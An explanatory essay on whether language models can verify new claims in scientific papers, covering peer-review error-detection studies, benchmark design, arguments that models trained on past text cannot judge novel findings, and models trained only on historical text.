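# Can a Language Model Verify the New Claims in a Scientific Paper?

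## What it takes to verify a new claim

Most scientific papers contain at least one new claim, a statement that the authors present as their own result and that earlier literature does not already establish. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it normally goes through peer review, in which editors send it to a few other researchers in the field, called referees, who read it and advise on whether to accept it. Many referees now read with the help of a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that can answer questions about a document. Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing. Some venues run the model themselves. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had an automated system write a review of each of 22,977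 papers submitted to its 2026 conference, alongside at least two human reviews.

Verifying a claim means showing that it is correct with a check that would probably have failed if the claim were false. A plausibility judgement is weaker, because it uses only background knowledge and the text to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

A case from economics shows the gap between judging whether a claim is plausible and verifying it. In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) about the effect of AI on scientific discovery, and other researchers discussed it widely. In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that, after a confidential internal review, it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Writing for the Good Science Project, one reader recalled doubting the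 paper from its text months before the announcement. The reader had asked whether a first-year graduate student would have had time to classify 3,000 sets of lab notes by hand, in several unfamiliar technical fields. The suspicion was right, but it was a plausibility judgement and could not have settled the matter, because an unusually industrious student with real data would have aroused the same suspicion.

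### Three questions about a paper

A careful reader can nearly always tell from a paper's text whether the paper is internally consistent, and can often tell whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. The text seldom shows whether the evidence is what the authors say it is.

The first check is whether a paper's statements agree with each other. If the abstract gives a 2.5-fold speed-up and the results section gives 2.25-fold, a reader can tell that one of them is wrong without knowing the field. This example comes from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit that tested whether models noticed altered passages in manuscripts. Another alteration added "p = 0.08" to a claim of significant improvement. Researchers conventionally call a result significant only when p, the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no real effect, is below 0.05.

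The same researchers changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". To catch that change, a reader has to compare the sentence with the results and judge how much they support, which takes some knowledge of how the field draws inferences. The paper also has to include the steps needed to check the claim. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) deleted the sentence in one psychology paper that explained how the main outcome measure was calculated. A reader of the shortened paper can say that the conclusion can't be checked, but not that it is wrong.

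The most informative figures on whether evidence is genuine come from the medical journal *Anaesthesia*. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed 526 randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance) submitted to the journal. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet of every patient's measurements, and in 6 of the 373 (2%) for which he had only the manuscript and supporting documents. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the journal at first requested spreadsheets only from trials that had already aroused suspicion, and later from the countries that submitted most. The verdicts were also one editor's judgement.

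Still, a re-examination of the later submissions supports the same conclusion. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) examined 209 of them, including 35 with faults serious enough to warrant retraction. Patient-level data had been available for all 35. The journal's investigations had found no faults that serious in the 71 trials without such data, but it is hard to believe that none of those trials had any. Bramley and colleagues also looked for features of the manuscript or its registration that would identify a bad trial, and found a few weak indicators, such as fewer authors, but no reliable ones.

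False data are sometimes visible in a paper's text. Without seeing a spreadsheet, Carlisle judged that three trials contained false data. One reported 32 rates, every one with an even numerator, and in another, 21 of 23 p values were incorrect. Having the spreadsheet doesn't guarantee detection either. Carlisle overlooked repeated sequences of numbers in one trial until its fourth revision, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that fabricated patient data can look statistically plausible. According to the *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, several systematic reviews concluded that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19 after including trials that appear to have been partly or wholly fabricated. One of those trials had a spreadsheet with repeating blocks of data. When the suspect trials were excluded, there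 was no longer a clear benefit.

### What would verify each kind of claim

New claims differ in where the decisive check lies.

| New claim | What verifies it | What the paper alone provides |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Following its proof step by step | The proof, if the authors wrote it out in full |
| A computed result, such as a simulation or a statistical estimate | Running the code on the data again | A description of the code and data |
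| An experimental finding | New data | The authors' summary of their own data |
| A statement about earlier work | Reading that work | A citation and a paraphrase |

A theorem is easier to verify than most new claims because the evidence for it is an argument that appears in the paper. Some authors also supply a formal proof in a language such as Lean, which a program can check step by step.

Researchers have settled on separate terms for the middle two rows. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) defines reproducibility as getting the reported finding again from the same analysis of the same data, and replicability as getting similar findings when testing the same question in new data. Robustness, which falls between them, is whether other reasonable analyses of the same data agree. The distinction matters because a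 false finding can be reproduced. A successful reproduction verifies the calculation, since it would have failed if the calculation had been wrong. But the same code run on the same data would give the published numbers even if the data were invented or the effect were a fluke.

Neither check is routinely possible. The Center for Open Science coordinated much of a programme that examined claims from social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. Its researchers assessed 600 papers for reproducibility and found that data were available for only 24% of them. They also tried to replicate 164 papers, and 49% replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original.

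One paper usually includes several kinds of claim. A paper on a drug trial may include a statement that nobody has tested this dose before, an estimate that the drug shortens illness by two days, and a conclusion that it works in patients like those in the trial. A model might check the first claim with a search engine and recompute the second from the trial's data, but checking the third requires testing the drug on more patients. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a model can verify each claim than whether it can verify the whole paper.

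### How a language model reads a paper

Developers train a language model on billions of pieces of text, then adjust it to favour the answers people prefer. The trained model is a very large set of numbers and contains no library of papers to search. Its training data contain little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. If a referee gives that model a paper from November 2026, it can get the new result only from the paper and whatever else it can fetch.

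The model receives the document as tokens, which are fragments of words or images. Length is no longer much of an obstacle. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) reports that the typesetting source of a paper averaged 20,000 to 28,000 tokens, and Anthropic's current models accept a million. Format has caused more trouble. In the same tests, Google's models received each PDF page as an image, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's received an image and the extracted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, reported no problems in 64.9% of the flawed papers when it received them as PDFs. It found the known error about twice as often when given the typesetting source (24.1% of papers against 11.0%). A model can report no errors because it read the file badly, though newer models may well not have this weakness.

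Current models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, such as the lines of a derivation, where an older model would have replied at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this use of extra computing at answer time is widespread among developers. The technique has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science.

Three additions let a model do more than read the paper. Retrieval fetches outside documents for it to read. Tools are programs it can call, such as a calculator or a code interpreter. An agent is a model that works in several steps and chooses which tools to use as it goes. Skepthical, a reviewing system built by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*), combines all three. One part retrieves the cited papers and compares them with what the manuscript says about them. Another passes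 equations to computer-algebra software, and a third writes and runs Python code to test whether the paper's numbers are consistent. If an equation is wrong, the algebra software will probably show a mismatch, so this is verification in the strict sense, though only of that equation. The Python code works from the numbers in the manuscript and can't check them against the raw data unless somebody supplies the data.

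### Measuring a checker

A flag is a passage that a model reports as containing an error. Suppose a model reads ten papers. Five are sound, and the other five contain two errors each. The model raises twelve flags, and six point to real errors. Of the six mistaken flags, four are in the flawed papers and two are in the same sound paper.

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of the known errors that the model found: 6 of 10, or 60%.
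- Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors: 6 of 12, or 50%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound papers that it wrongly flagged: 1 of 5, or 20%.

Studies use different names for their error measures. Zubeldia and colleagues report a "false-positive rate", meaning the share of flags that are wrong, counted on papers they had not altered. This is closer to one minus precision than to a false-alarm rate.

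Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing where the errors are, and one way to know is to plant them. Zubeldia and colleagues had an AI model edit the source files of recent preprints. The changes ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to percentages that added up to more than 100. They chose papers that appeared after the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested, to guard against contamination, which occurs when a test's answers are in a model's training data.

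Planted errors make recall easy to count, but they may be unlike the mistakes scientists make. Litvak, who planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, found the first batch too easy and devised subtler ones, and also concedes that nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. When someone plants an error by changing one sentence of a finished paper, the rest of the paper still contradicts it, and some test designers keep the contradicting passages on purpose. But an author who has misunderstood an experiment tends to repeat the misunderstanding in the abstract, the tables and the discussion. A test built on planted errors can therefore lean heavily towards checking whether a paper agrees with itself, which is the question the text helps most to answer.

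The alternative is to collect natural errors, which researchers made in their own papers and which came to light through a correction, withdrawal or retraction. Zhang and Abernethy began with 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint server because of critical errors. They kept 1,225 whose withdrawal notice clearly named an error that a reader could plausibly find in the manuscript. They excluded, among others, papers withdrawn because of bugs in code or unreliable raw data. These exclusions were sensible for their purpose, but they mean that we can infer almost nothing from a high score on the collection about whether a model can tell genuine evidence from false.

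Lists of natural errors are also incomplete. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) describes a collection of 83 papers with published corrections or retractions, 76 of which have exactly one error on record. Some of these papers surely contain other errors. A model that finds an unlisted error gets no credit, and its measured precision falls if the scorer treats every unlisted flag as false. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had a similar difficulty when it tested its own system on withdrawn papers. Some reviews correctly identified a problem but did not count because they did not exactly match the withdrawal notice.

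Even deciding whether a flag matches the known error takes judgement. Zhang and Abernethy had two language models do this. For the same set of flags from OpenAI's o3, one judge found a match in 80.4% of papers and the other in 50.2%. Measuring precision requires someone to examine each flag on its merits. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this by hand for 316 flags, but used planted errors instead to measure recall.

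### What human referees check

Journals expect referees to examine the methods, judge whether the conclusions follow, and catch errors and misconduct. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue that AI tools should be compared with what referees achieve in practice, which is modest. Agreement between referees of the same manuscript averages about 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a 1998 experiment the paper cites, referees found on average two of the eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript, and 16% of referees found none.

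*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger test with 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each referee received three papers with nine major errors apiece. On average, they reported 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

These counts may understate what referees noticed. One referee in a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors later explained in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that the paper was plainly unpublishable, so the referee had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wished. But stopping early cannot be the whole explanation. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, referees who did not recommend rejection, and so had no fatal flaw to stop at, found fewer errors than those who recommended it.

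Referees also work mostly from the manuscript, as a model does when it is given nothing else. In interviews for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, most participants who had reviewed papers said they do not ask for data or code unless the conference requires it. Bramley and colleagues found no offer to share code in any of their 209 trial manuscripts.

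Authors will often send the material if a journal asks. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) followed 68 trials whose authors had received such a request from *Anaesthesia*. They sent patient data for 59 trials (87%) and usable code for far fewer. For six trials, the authors replied that they had found errors in their own manuscripts, with no prompting beyond the request.

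## The argument that a model trained on past knowledge cannot judge new findings

Some researchers think that checking new results is beyond a language model in principle, however well it scores on tests. One respondent to a survey on AI and peer review by IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, wrote that AI "can only draw from what is already in the LLM" (the large language model), whereas research should contribute something new. In steps, the argument is:

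1. A language model learns from text that people wrote before its knowledge cutoff.
2. It judges a claim by how well the claim fits that text.
3. A new claim is not in that text, and an important one may contradict it.
4. The model therefore cannot tell correct new claims from incorrect ones, and it will tend to reject the correct ones that matter most.

The dispute is mainly about whether a model can judge a paper by anything other than how well the paper's claims fit earlier text, and whether human referees have a better basis for judgment.

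### Majority opinion in the training text

The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) present one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Theory Is All You Need*. They start from how a model is trained. It learns to predict the next word from the words before it, so the more often an idea appears in the training text, the more likely the model is to repeat it. On their account, a model makes true statements only because people happened to write them more often than false ones.

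Felin and Holweg imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything published until then. It would describe Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun as a delusion, because the works of Aristotle, Ptolemy and their many followers would far outnumber those of Copernicus. It would describe astrology more favourably, because the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had promoted it in popular writings. The model would have only word frequencies to use, so it could not determine that Galileo was right and Brahe wrong.

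Felin and Holweg's longer example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that humans can't either. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought it impossible. In 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. Felin and Holweg call the Wrights' position a "data-belief asymmetry", a belief stronger than the existing evidence warrants. Such a belief can be useful because it leads people to run experiments that produce the missing evidence. They argue that a system that kept its beliefs in proportion to existing data would never have started experimenting.

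This is a persuasive account of why people pursue unlikely ideas, but a referee reads the paper after the experiments are done, when there is evidence to examine. People who watched the Wrights fly could accept that they had flown without any data-belief asymmetry. Felin and Holweg also acknowledge that they picked a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be correct. Plenty of other inventors were just as convinced and failed, so the strength of an author's conviction won't help a referee tell whether the author is right.

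The people who were wrong about flight were among the best-qualified experts of their day. Kelvin, for example, had worked on gases and fluids, which bears directly on the problem. Human referees have also learned from past knowledge, so if learning from it disqualifies a model, it would have disqualified Kelvin too.

Learning to predict text does not commit a model to the majority view either, because each prediction depends on the words that come before it. To predict well, a model trained on both Ptolemy and Copernicus must be able to continue a page of either in that author's own terms. How often a view appears in the training data should matter most when the context gives little guidance, as with a bare question about Galileo, and much less when the context includes a thirty-page paper. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct answers,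 regardless of how many people have written them.

An online reply from April 2024, *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to show how context affects a model's answers. Asked whether an ordinary table is conscious, the model said no. When it was also told to act as a creative scientist who justifies unexpected phenomena, it speculated that the table's particles might give rise to some awareness. So a model can produce a minority opinion. This answers only half of the objection, because a model that will defend conscious tables on request would presumably defend astrology too, and it still needs a way to decide which minority opinions are right.

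One way to judge a new finding is to check the work. According to Kepler's third law, published in 1619, the square of the time *T* that a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance *a* from the Sun. If we measure *T* in Earth years and *a* in multiples of the Earth's distance, Mars takes 1.88 years at a distance of 1.524, so *T*² is 3.53 and *a*³ is 3.54. Jupiter takes 11.86 years at a distance of 5.20, so *T*² is 140.7 and *a*³ is 140.6. An astronomer in 1633 who was certain that the Earth stood still could have done these calculations and found that the results agree. If Kepler had proposed *a*² instead of *a*³, the same astronomer would have got 2.32 for Mars and seen that it did not match 3.53.

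A reader can follow a derivation without already believing its conclusion. Arithmetic is enough to check that the published periods and distances obey the law, but it doesn't show that the distances are right or that the Earth moves. Brahe's own system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, gives the same numbers.

Felin and Holweg would object that a model does not follow steps and only repeats the wording of reasoning in its training data. They cite experiments in which slight changes to a well-known puzzle made models fail. But they wrote in 2024 and said they were discussing AI "in its past and current state". Language models have since proved theorems that no earlier text contained, which would be hard to do by repetition.

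When nobody can check a claim directly, its fit with background knowledge still matters, but that fit can depend heavily on how recent the knowledge is. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) considers a rule that rates a theory as more likely in advance the better it agrees with the structure of physics that experiments have already confirmed. The rule would have counted strongly against general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, if applied with the physics of 1900. By 1915, special relativity had joined the confirmed part of physics, and the rule would have favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's. A model whose training data ends before such a shift is in the same position as a physicist in 1900, at least until somebody gives it the newer work.

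### Knowledge that experts do not write down

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, think that models lack the tacit knowledge experts use to judge new work, which is a different problem from being unwilling to disagree with the majority. People use tacit knowledge without being able to state it fully. Scientists acquire much of it by talking to each other in small groups, and models do not take part in those conversations.

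Their main case comes from Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. He sent a small group of them a physics professor's radical critique of the standard detectors, which compare beams of light travelling through evacuated tubes. The physicists thought the paper was competently written, and one said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they decided not to study it further.

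Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and had not come across similar work by him. The author had little record of scientific accomplishment. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited one another. The style was wrong in ways that were hard to specify, and the paper resembled the anti-relativity papers that physicists had stopped taking seriously. Collins added that the physicists' training had taught them where to direct their attention.

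None of the eight reasons is about whether the paper's argument is correct. The physicists were judging whether the paper was plausible enough to spend time on, and their judgement was probably sensible. A referee who has agreed to read a paper has to check the argument itself. We also can't learn from this case how accurate such instincts are, because the respondents didn't go on to check the paper.

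Several of the reasons are also available to a model with a search tool, which can look up a journal, an author's publications and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone. They reply that physicists would not be comfortable relying on statistics of this kind, and that relying on them would rule out all innovation from the start. But an unknown author in an unknown journal would also have trouble with the human criteria. One of the physicists acknowledged this, mentioning "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein".

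Collins and Thorne give a better example from the early history of a type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from the published circuit diagram would naturally stand its capacitor, a component about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser would fail. Those who had spent time with a group whose laser worked tended to copy that group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This worked because it kept the connecting lead short, though people did not widely understand or describe the reason until later. A reader could have found every line of the diagram correct and still not known that a laser built from it might not work.

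This limits how well a model, or a human referee from outside the successful groups, can check an experimental paper from its text. The limit weakens as people write the knowledge down, so it should be greatest for the newest techniques, which new claims often involve.

Collins and Thorne also tried to show that models cannot reason beyond existing written discussion. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One holds a car and the others each hold a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers to swap the contestant's box for the remaining one. Swapping doubles the chance of winning the car. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne told 20 models that survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game, and asked whether the contestant should swap. All 20 advised swapping. When people were asked the same question, all ten usable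 answers raised the possibility that a goat was now worth more than a car.

The comparison was not quite even. Collins and Thorne had first explained the original problem and its solution to the human respondents, which would encourage anyone to look for what had changed. They also discarded four of the 14 human replies, including one that was just "yes", the answer all the models gave.

Collins and Thorne expect models to solve this puzzle soon because people will have published discussions of it, without the models getting any better at reasoning. Their paper contains some evidence against that explanation. Collins invented a version of the game in which the goats defecate on the way into their boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne write that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

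They have better evidence for a failure they call overshadowing, in which a model responds to a very familiar text instead of the one it was given. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat was already dead when it went into the box. It gave the chance of finding the cat alive as 50%. A model that makes this mistake with a paper could miss the one point on which the paper differs from a well-known result.

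### Routine work and rare discoveries

The neuroscientist Giorgio Gilestro made a narrower claim in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Academica's *AI-powered reviewing tools like LLMs must first be reviewed themselves*, he says peer review serves both to validate routine work and to recognise the rare discovery that challenges an established framework. He argues that humans can do both, while current AI tools lack what human experience brings to a review. He would like algorithms to handle the syntax so that people can judge the significance.

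Judging a finding's significance is different from judging its correctness. A referee can confirm every line of a proof without noticing that it overturns anything. The part of Gilestro's article more relevant to correctness is a passage that Tournier posted online. Gilestro writes that researchers know which protocols are robust and which are unreliable, whereas a model can only reflect the literature, where authors sometimes exaggerate. Specialists also know when a technique that has barely begun to appear in the training data should replace an older one. Retrieval can help with the newer technique once somebody has published it, but it won't help much with a protocol that fails half the time if nobody has reported the failures.

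It is also doubtful that human referees often recognise the rare discovery. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list resistance to heterodox findings as a well-known problem of human review, and failure to recognise or reward novelty as a reported problem of AI. In an opinion article, *AI as a Tool to Counteract Anti-Innovative Scientific Systems*, Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega (2026) argue that academia rewards conformity and that AI could help make review more open to risky research. Nesseler expects the opposite in another opinion article, *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*.

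Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the sharpest case about rare discoveries in a position paper called "LLMs can't jump". As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports, he divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction works out what follows from fixed rules, induction generalises from examples, and abduction proposes a cause for something surprising. He thinks models can deduce, generalise and choose the best of several known explanations, but can't invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

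Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it, Newton's theory agreed with almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet they named Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system built to reduce its errors would also have added a planet. Einstein instead imagined an observer in free fall, who would feel no gravity, and Zahavy thinks this required experience of having a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes the related argument that a theory can absorb small discrepancies through corrections, but an unbounded contradiction requires new axioms.

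Even if Zahavy is right, his argument concerns the person who writes the paper, whereas a referee is given the new assumptions in the paper itself. Zahavy concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and a large part of checking a theoretical paper is working out whether its conclusions follow from its assumptions.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of whether a model can recognise a conceptual change without remembering the history. The experimenters gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of rival explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's older theory of the aether, and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing account. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when the pairs carried their usual names. When the experimenters replaced every name with an arbitrary one but kept the statistics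 on how well each explanation fitted the data, its score fell to 48%, about what guessing would give (50%). The model still got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the formula.

Two episodes that the experimenters made up complicate what looks like strong support for the argument. No history book describes these episodes, yet using the usual names raised the model's score on them from 25% to 83%. The names must therefore have supplied meaning as well as memories, and a human physicist would also struggle if every term lost its meaning. The model is also small by current standards.

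Bhardwaj (2026) objects on different grounds, arguing in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* that models have no stake in whether a finding is true and "cannot be embarrassed to be wrong". This may be a good reason to keep a person responsible for the decision, but it has little bearing on accuracy, since a pocket calculator gives correct answers without having any stake in them.

### What no reader can get from the text

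One part of the argument holds despite all of these replies. Felin and Holweg write that a model cannot get at the truth beyond what is in the text, for example by running an experiment. The 2024 reply to them rejects most of their case but accepts that a model unable to act on its surroundings cannot produce new knowledge about them. If a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by eight points, a model cannot tell from reasoning about the manuscript whether anybody measured those patients.

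The obstacle here is a shortage of material, and a model trained on later text would still face it. A human who has only the manuscript faces it too. At *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle seldom found false data without the patient spreadsheets. Giving a model the data, the code or the means to run an experiment can remove part of the obstacle. The 2024 reply makes a similar point, that an experiment is a sequence of actions and a model might learn to choose actions as it learns to choose words.

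Human experts still have some advantages. They may have used the same apparatus, and they can ask a colleague whether anybody else has got the method to work. But these advantages depend on the individual expert's experience, so an editor can't assume that whoever agreed to review the paper has them.

### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers can also test the argument by building something close to Felin and Holweg's imaginary model of 1633. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of this early in 2026. He suggested giving an AI system all knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system has to learn from old texts alone. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a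 modern model to behave as if its cutoff were earlier does not reliably remove what it learned from later texts.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt. Its developer, Michael Hla, trained a model with 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on text from before 1900. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists further stages: more training on physics texts of the period, fine-tuning on examples, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and was aimed here at discovery. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text published before 1905, which covered Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

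If a model of this size failed, we would learn very little, because we couldn't tell whether the old texts or the small size was to blame. Modern models with three billion parameters are poor at research physics even though their training data covers relativity. Success would be more interesting but hard to trust. The model card for GPT-1900 states that the standard version of the base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and Hla made a cleaner version. Reinforcement learning could also leak later knowledge, because whoever designs the rewards knows what Einstein found.

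In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured the probability talkie assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar fall around the cutoff in models trained on historical text, using 2,344 events.

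These curves fit the claim that a model is more surprised by events after its cutoff, but they are weaker evidence than they look. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reports that surprise at later events also rose in other models trained on older text, whether or not that text stopped in 1840. One of those models had been trained on a collection that included the work used in the test. Surprise also doesn't imply rejection, since a reader can find a result astonishing and still see that the proof is sound.

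A programming test on talkie more directly tests whether a model can use unfamiliar material. Levine and colleagues gave models trained only on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years later, and asked them to write new ones. In one case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its training text contained no Python, so it could not have found this answer by repeating the majority opinion of 1930.

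The achievement is small, since every correct program was one simple line or a slight change to one of the examples, and models of the same design trained on modern web pages did far better. Still, the old-text models improved slowly with size, which the strict argument gives no reason to expect.

Even talkie is too weak to stand in for an expert of its period. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, its conversational version scored 22.6, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Errors in the scanned text are part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on old books transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleanup recovered much of the loss. Their filter also let some later history through, so talkie has some knowledge of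 the United Nations and the division of Germany. They planned a much larger model for the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest of its kind.

Hassabis's test also requires more than refereeing does, because the model must come up with the theory itself. In a fairer test, a capable model trained only on texts from before 1905 would be given two versions of Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, one with an error planted in the derivation. If the model could identify the faulty version, it would have judged a revolutionary paper correctly without any later knowledge. Talkie would be unsuitable for this test even if it were stronger, because relativity was already in print by 1930.

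### What the argument predicts

If models judge claims by their fit with earlier text, their accuracy should fall as claims differ more from that text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites some evidence of this from 2021 experiments, in which language models did worse on text from after their training period and making them larger did not by itself solve the problem. But a fall in accuracy alone wouldn't prove much, because people also find unfamiliar work harder to check.

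The kind of mistake a model makes would be more informative. A model that judges claims by their fit with past knowledge should wrongly flag sound papers with surprising conclusions and miss errors in papers with conventional ones. To test this, researchers would need to give the model and experts the same set of papers, similar in difficulty, with both correct and incorrect examples of surprising and conventional conclusions. If the model's mistakes are no more biased towards conventional conclusions than the experts' are, the argument gives no reason to prefer the experts.

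Another test could use invented worlds. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving AI systems worlds with hidden laws and asking them to find the theory. Researchers could also use such worlds to test whether a model can check claims, by making the laws contradict ordinary physics and asking it which of several derivations is valid. A model that kept replacing the invented laws with Newton's would be overshadowed in Collins and Thorne's sense, but if it reliably followed the invented laws, its answers would be hard to explain as repetition of its training text. Variants of the Monty Hall problem could serve the same purpose, provided that the experimenters write new ones for each test and don't publish them first.

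The argument also implies that models should not predict experimental results better than experts, who have read much of the same literature and also have the conversations and laboratory experience that Collins, Thorne and Gilestro consider decisive. A fair test would use only results first published after the model's cutoff. If models predicted those results better than experts did, then either the literature contains more than specialists extract from it, or unwritten knowledge is worth less than its defenders believe. A correct prediction would still be only a judgement of plausibility, and the experiment would still have to be done.

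## Checking language, reporting and arithmetic

Some checks hardly depend on whether a paper's finding is true. A reader with no opinion about the result can correct the paper's grammar, check whether a trial report states how many patients dropped out, or redo a multiplication. The argument about past knowledge is weak here, and models do many of these jobs well. They are less reliable when the fault is an omission.

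### Grammar and style

Researchers usually score grammar correction by comparing a system's edits with human editors' changes to the same sentences. A needless edit counts as an error, so a model loses marks for rewriting a correct sentence to make it smoother.

Smoother wording can also change a paper's claim. "Patients who took the drug had fewer relapses" might become "the drug prevented relapses", which asserts a cause. "We found no significant difference" might become "there was no difference", which a small study can't show. Both edits are good English, and an author who needed help with English may well not notice the change. It is safer to ask the model for a list of errors with suggested corrections than for a rewritten text.

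Writing flags can greatly outnumber more serious ones. In early 2025, YesNoError, a service that runs models over published research, listed 1,333 flagged papers on its web page *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*. Of these, 1,256 had a writing flag and 180 had a mathematical one. Some of the writing flags were probably not the authors' fault. The service criticised a paper on sweeteners for leftover typesetting code around trademark symbols, which almost certainly came from converting the file to text. It criticised another paper for spelling the drug NLY01 with a letter O instead of a zero, a common conversion error.

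### Reporting checklists

Medical journals ask authors to report certain details so that readers can judge how a study was done. The CONSORT checklist lists these details for randomised trials. Its 2010 version has 37 items, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence. The items cover only whether a paper reports these details adequately, so a paper about a fabricated trial could satisfy all 37.

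Two studies from 2025 found almost the same accuracy but drew opposite conclusions. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini about each reporting item separately. Reviewers examined 2,210 of the model's decisions on 70 trials and judged 81.2% correct and 10.4% partly correct. Srinivasan and colleagues counted both as agreement with experts, reported a total of 91.7%, and concluded that models could audit trial reports on a large scale.

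*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models with experts on 150 trials. Two methodologists labelled every item independently and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models, matched the experts on 80.6% of items, but He and colleagues concluded that models cannot reliably detect omissions.

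The pessimistic reading of 80% is closer to the truth, because most items in a published trial are adequately reported. The experts in the study by He and colleagues passed 69.7% of items, so a program that passed every item would have agreed with them on 69.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was at most 0.28 for any model. On the items that the experts had marked as badly reported, which are the ones an editor most wants to find, the best F1 was 0.385. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

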